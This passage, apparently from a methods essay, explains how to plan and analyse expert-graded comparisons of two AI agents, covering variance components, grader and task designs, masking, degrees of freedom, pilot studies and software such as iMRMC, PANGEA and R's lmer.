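If only 40 tasks are available, giving each of the five graders separate runs would help. Assuming half of the 0.04 is luck, this moves 0.02 from the task term to the remaining term and raises power from 0.47 to about 0.58. The graders do no extra work, but the agents must produce 400 episodes instead of 80.

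An investigator can check whether graders agree by dividing ten of them into five pairs, each sharing a separate set of 20 tasks. This design takes 400 readings of 100 tasks and gives power of about 0.77. That is somewhat less than with ten separate sets, but the pairing could reveal a grader who skims the transcripts.

The invented value for σ²_TC is plausible. *DeltaScience* (2026) tested agents five times on each of 65 scientific problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0 to 10.5 that reflects the choice of problems. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points and a standard deviation of 22 points for the differences on individual problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives a σ²_TC of about 0.023 for scores averaged over five runs. It would be higher for single runs.

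The value for σ²_TR matters more and is harder to justify. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 would reduce power to about 0.2 with five graders, whether or not they shared tasks, and to about 0.4 with ten. When graders disagree this much about which agent is better, only adding graders can increase power.

### Graders who know only their own field

A lawyer can't grade a nurse's work, so graders and tasks can't be fully crossed in a study that covers several professions. The natural solution is to cross them within each profession, as in radiology's grouped designs.

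Those designs usually assume that the investigator randomly assigns readers and cases to groups. Here each profession comes with its own graders and tasks. Judd and colleagues advise that when groups are already formed, as they are here, the analyst should often treat the groups as a random factor. Suppose a study covers four professions, and the true difference between the agents varies across professions with a standard deviation of 0.10. Generalizing to professions as a whole would add 0.10²/4 = 0.0025 to the variance, nearly three times the whole variance of the ten-grader study above, and would leave only about three degrees of freedom.

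A company that employs only lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers can avoid this problem by treating the four professions as fixed, but its conclusion then covers only those professions. A claim about professional work in general requires many professions, even if each has only a few graders.

Graders within a profession may choose tasks they know well. Judd and colleagues show that such choices do not bias the comparison between two agents if every grader judges both, though they usually make the comparison less precise.

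### Agents with a recognisable style

Removing an agent's name from its work is easy and worth doing, but graders may still recognise the agent from its writing style. *DMAIC-Bench* gave its AI readers sealed packets without the agent's name or score, and measured agreement with the experts separately for the readers' own reports and for those of other agents.

If graders can recognise an agent by its style, the effect on the results depends on whether they share the same preferences. If some like the style and others dislike it, their disagreement adds to the agent-by-grader variance, σ²_TR, and widens the confidence interval, as it should. If they all favour the same company, the result is biased, but no variance in the model increases. The investigator could ask graders, after each grade, which agent they think did the work. Correct guesses would suggest that the masking had failed, although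 graders might also guess correctly because they know one agent is better. Putting all the work into the same template would make the agents harder to identify, but it would also remove differences in presentation that a customer may care about.

When a grader scores both agents' work on the same task, the first piece may also make the second look better or worse. The investigator can randomize the order, which balances this effect on average, and can ask graders directly which piece is better and by how much. Wen and Gallas model such differences as the sum of an average, a reader effect, a case effect and an error term. Their method works even if some graders skip some tasks.

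### When there are few tasks

The degrees-of-freedom formula treats the task-related part of the variance as known. Hillis and Schartz justify a similar assumption in their fixed-reader analysis by noting that studies typically have at least 50 cases. Long agent tasks are expensive to write and grade, so some investigators may have only ten or twenty.

With mean grades, the analyst can instead use the Satterthwaite approximation, as Judd and colleagues do. It accounts for how precisely the study estimates each part of the variance, including the part from tasks. With the invented variances and five graders sharing 40 tasks, it gives 28 degrees of freedom instead of 60, and power hardly changes. With ten tasks, it gives nine, while Hillis's formula gives 144. An analyst who used 144 would find a false difference between equally good agents about 8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

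### Planning without published variances

Nobody appears to have published a full set of variances for experts who grade agent episodes. The closest study is *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), in which three people rated all the sentences that several AI systems produced for 290 items. Differences between annotators made up 29.1 percent of the variance from random sources, differences between items 7.3 percent, and interactions between annotator and item 22.9 percent. These three sources, 59 percent in total, would cancel in a comparison of two systems.

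Three annotators were still too few to rank the systems reliably. Differences between systems accounted for only 0.7 percent of the total variance, and leaving out one annotator could change which system ranked first. Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last. By the paper's calculation, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 is uncertain because it is based on the variation among three people. Rating a sentence is also very different from grading an hour-long episode.

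Published agreement figures are a poor substitute. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared agents with and without additional instructions for medical research. Its two experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the agents, and their agreement coefficient was −0.15. The paper rightly treats the result as exploratory. But some of the disagreement may be due to one expert scoring more strictly than the other, so the larger gap between experts does not show whether the difference between agents is noise. Two experts are also too few to estimate how much other experts would disagree about which agent was better.

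Messing recommends a small pilot in which every judge grades every item. In Messing's test with AI judges, such a pilot led to the same broad advice as a study eight times as large. A pilot with five human graders would estimate σ²_TC reasonably well if it included enough tasks, but would estimate σ²_TR only roughly. It is safer to repeat the power calculation with several values of σ²_TR, as in the worked example, and choose a design that still has adequate power at a pessimistic value.

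Some AI researchers decide how large a study should be by simulating it instead of using a formula. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which studied AI-simulated patients for training counsellors, simulated 300 studies from a mixed model and concluded that five judges would give 80 percent power. The model treated the judges as random but the counsellors who had created the patients as fixed, so the power estimate applies to new judges but not to patients created by new counsellors. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated different numbers of items and ratings per item, and found that seven existing datasets had too few ratings to compare models reliably.

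Such simulations must keep track of who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that earlier approaches can overstate power because they treated ratings of different items as independent, although most annotators rate several items. In the worked example, leaving out σ²_TR and treating the 200 differences as independent would raise the calculated power of the study with five graders and separate tasks from 0.62 to 0.97.

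### Which tools accept the data

| Tool | Support study | Agent comparison with mean grades |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa sample-size program | Accepts it unchanged | Accepts it after a conversion of the variances |
| MRMCaov | Accepts it unchanged | Not suitable, because cases have no known status |
| RJafroc | Accepts it, including marks at faulty steps | Not designed for it |
| iMRMC | Accepts it, including missing readings | Can analyse differences between scores |
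| General mixed-model software | Only for averages, such as the share of correct verdicts | Accepts it unchanged |
| Judd and colleagues' web application | Only for averages | Sizes crossed, counterbalanced and grouped studies |
| PANGEA | Only for averages | Sizes studies with additional factors, such as runs or professions |

The choice of software depends on the figure of merit. *MRMCaov* is for studies in which the true status of every case is known, so it suits a support study but not grades that have no right answer. General mixed-model software handles such grades easily but can't analyse an AUC directly.

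Hillis and Schartz's program can size an agent comparison once the variances of the three-way model are in the form it needs:

$$\sigma^2_\varepsilon - \text{Cov}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{TC} + \sigma^2_{TRC}}{c}, \qquad \text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3 = \frac{\sigma^2_{TC}}{c}$$

For the crossed study in the worked example, these are 0.07/40 = 0.00175 and 0.04/40 = 0.001. With σ²_TR = 0.001, they give the same λ of 3.7.

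Judd and colleagues' application needs a different conversion. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their test-by-reader and test-by-case variances are half as large as the ones used here. An investigator would enter 0.0005 instead of 0.001 and 0.02 instead of 0.04, and leave 0.03 unchanged. Forgetting to halve the first two values would nearly double the calculated variance and make the study seem much weaker than it is.

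To analyse the finished study, the investigator can fit a mixed model in the statistical language R. For a fully crossed study with one episode per agent and task, Judd and colleagues' model becomes

`lmer(grade ~ agent + (agent | grader) + (agent | task) + (1 | grader:task))`

where the two agents again have the codes +1 and −1. The second and third terms let graders and tasks differ in how much they favour one agent. Tasks must have the same label for every grader who shares them. Judd and colleagues have seen published studies whose models treated shared items as if each participant had a separate set, which ignores the variation between items and produces too many false positives.

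The radiology programs and Judd and colleagues' application cannot size studies in which runs are nested within tasks or graders are nested within professions. FORRT's *PANGEA* page describes a power program that accepts any number of factors, fixed or random, in any valid arrangement. The program could size a study with several runs of each task and graders from several professions, but the investigator would have to supply a variance for each source, and most of these variances are still unknown for agent episodes.
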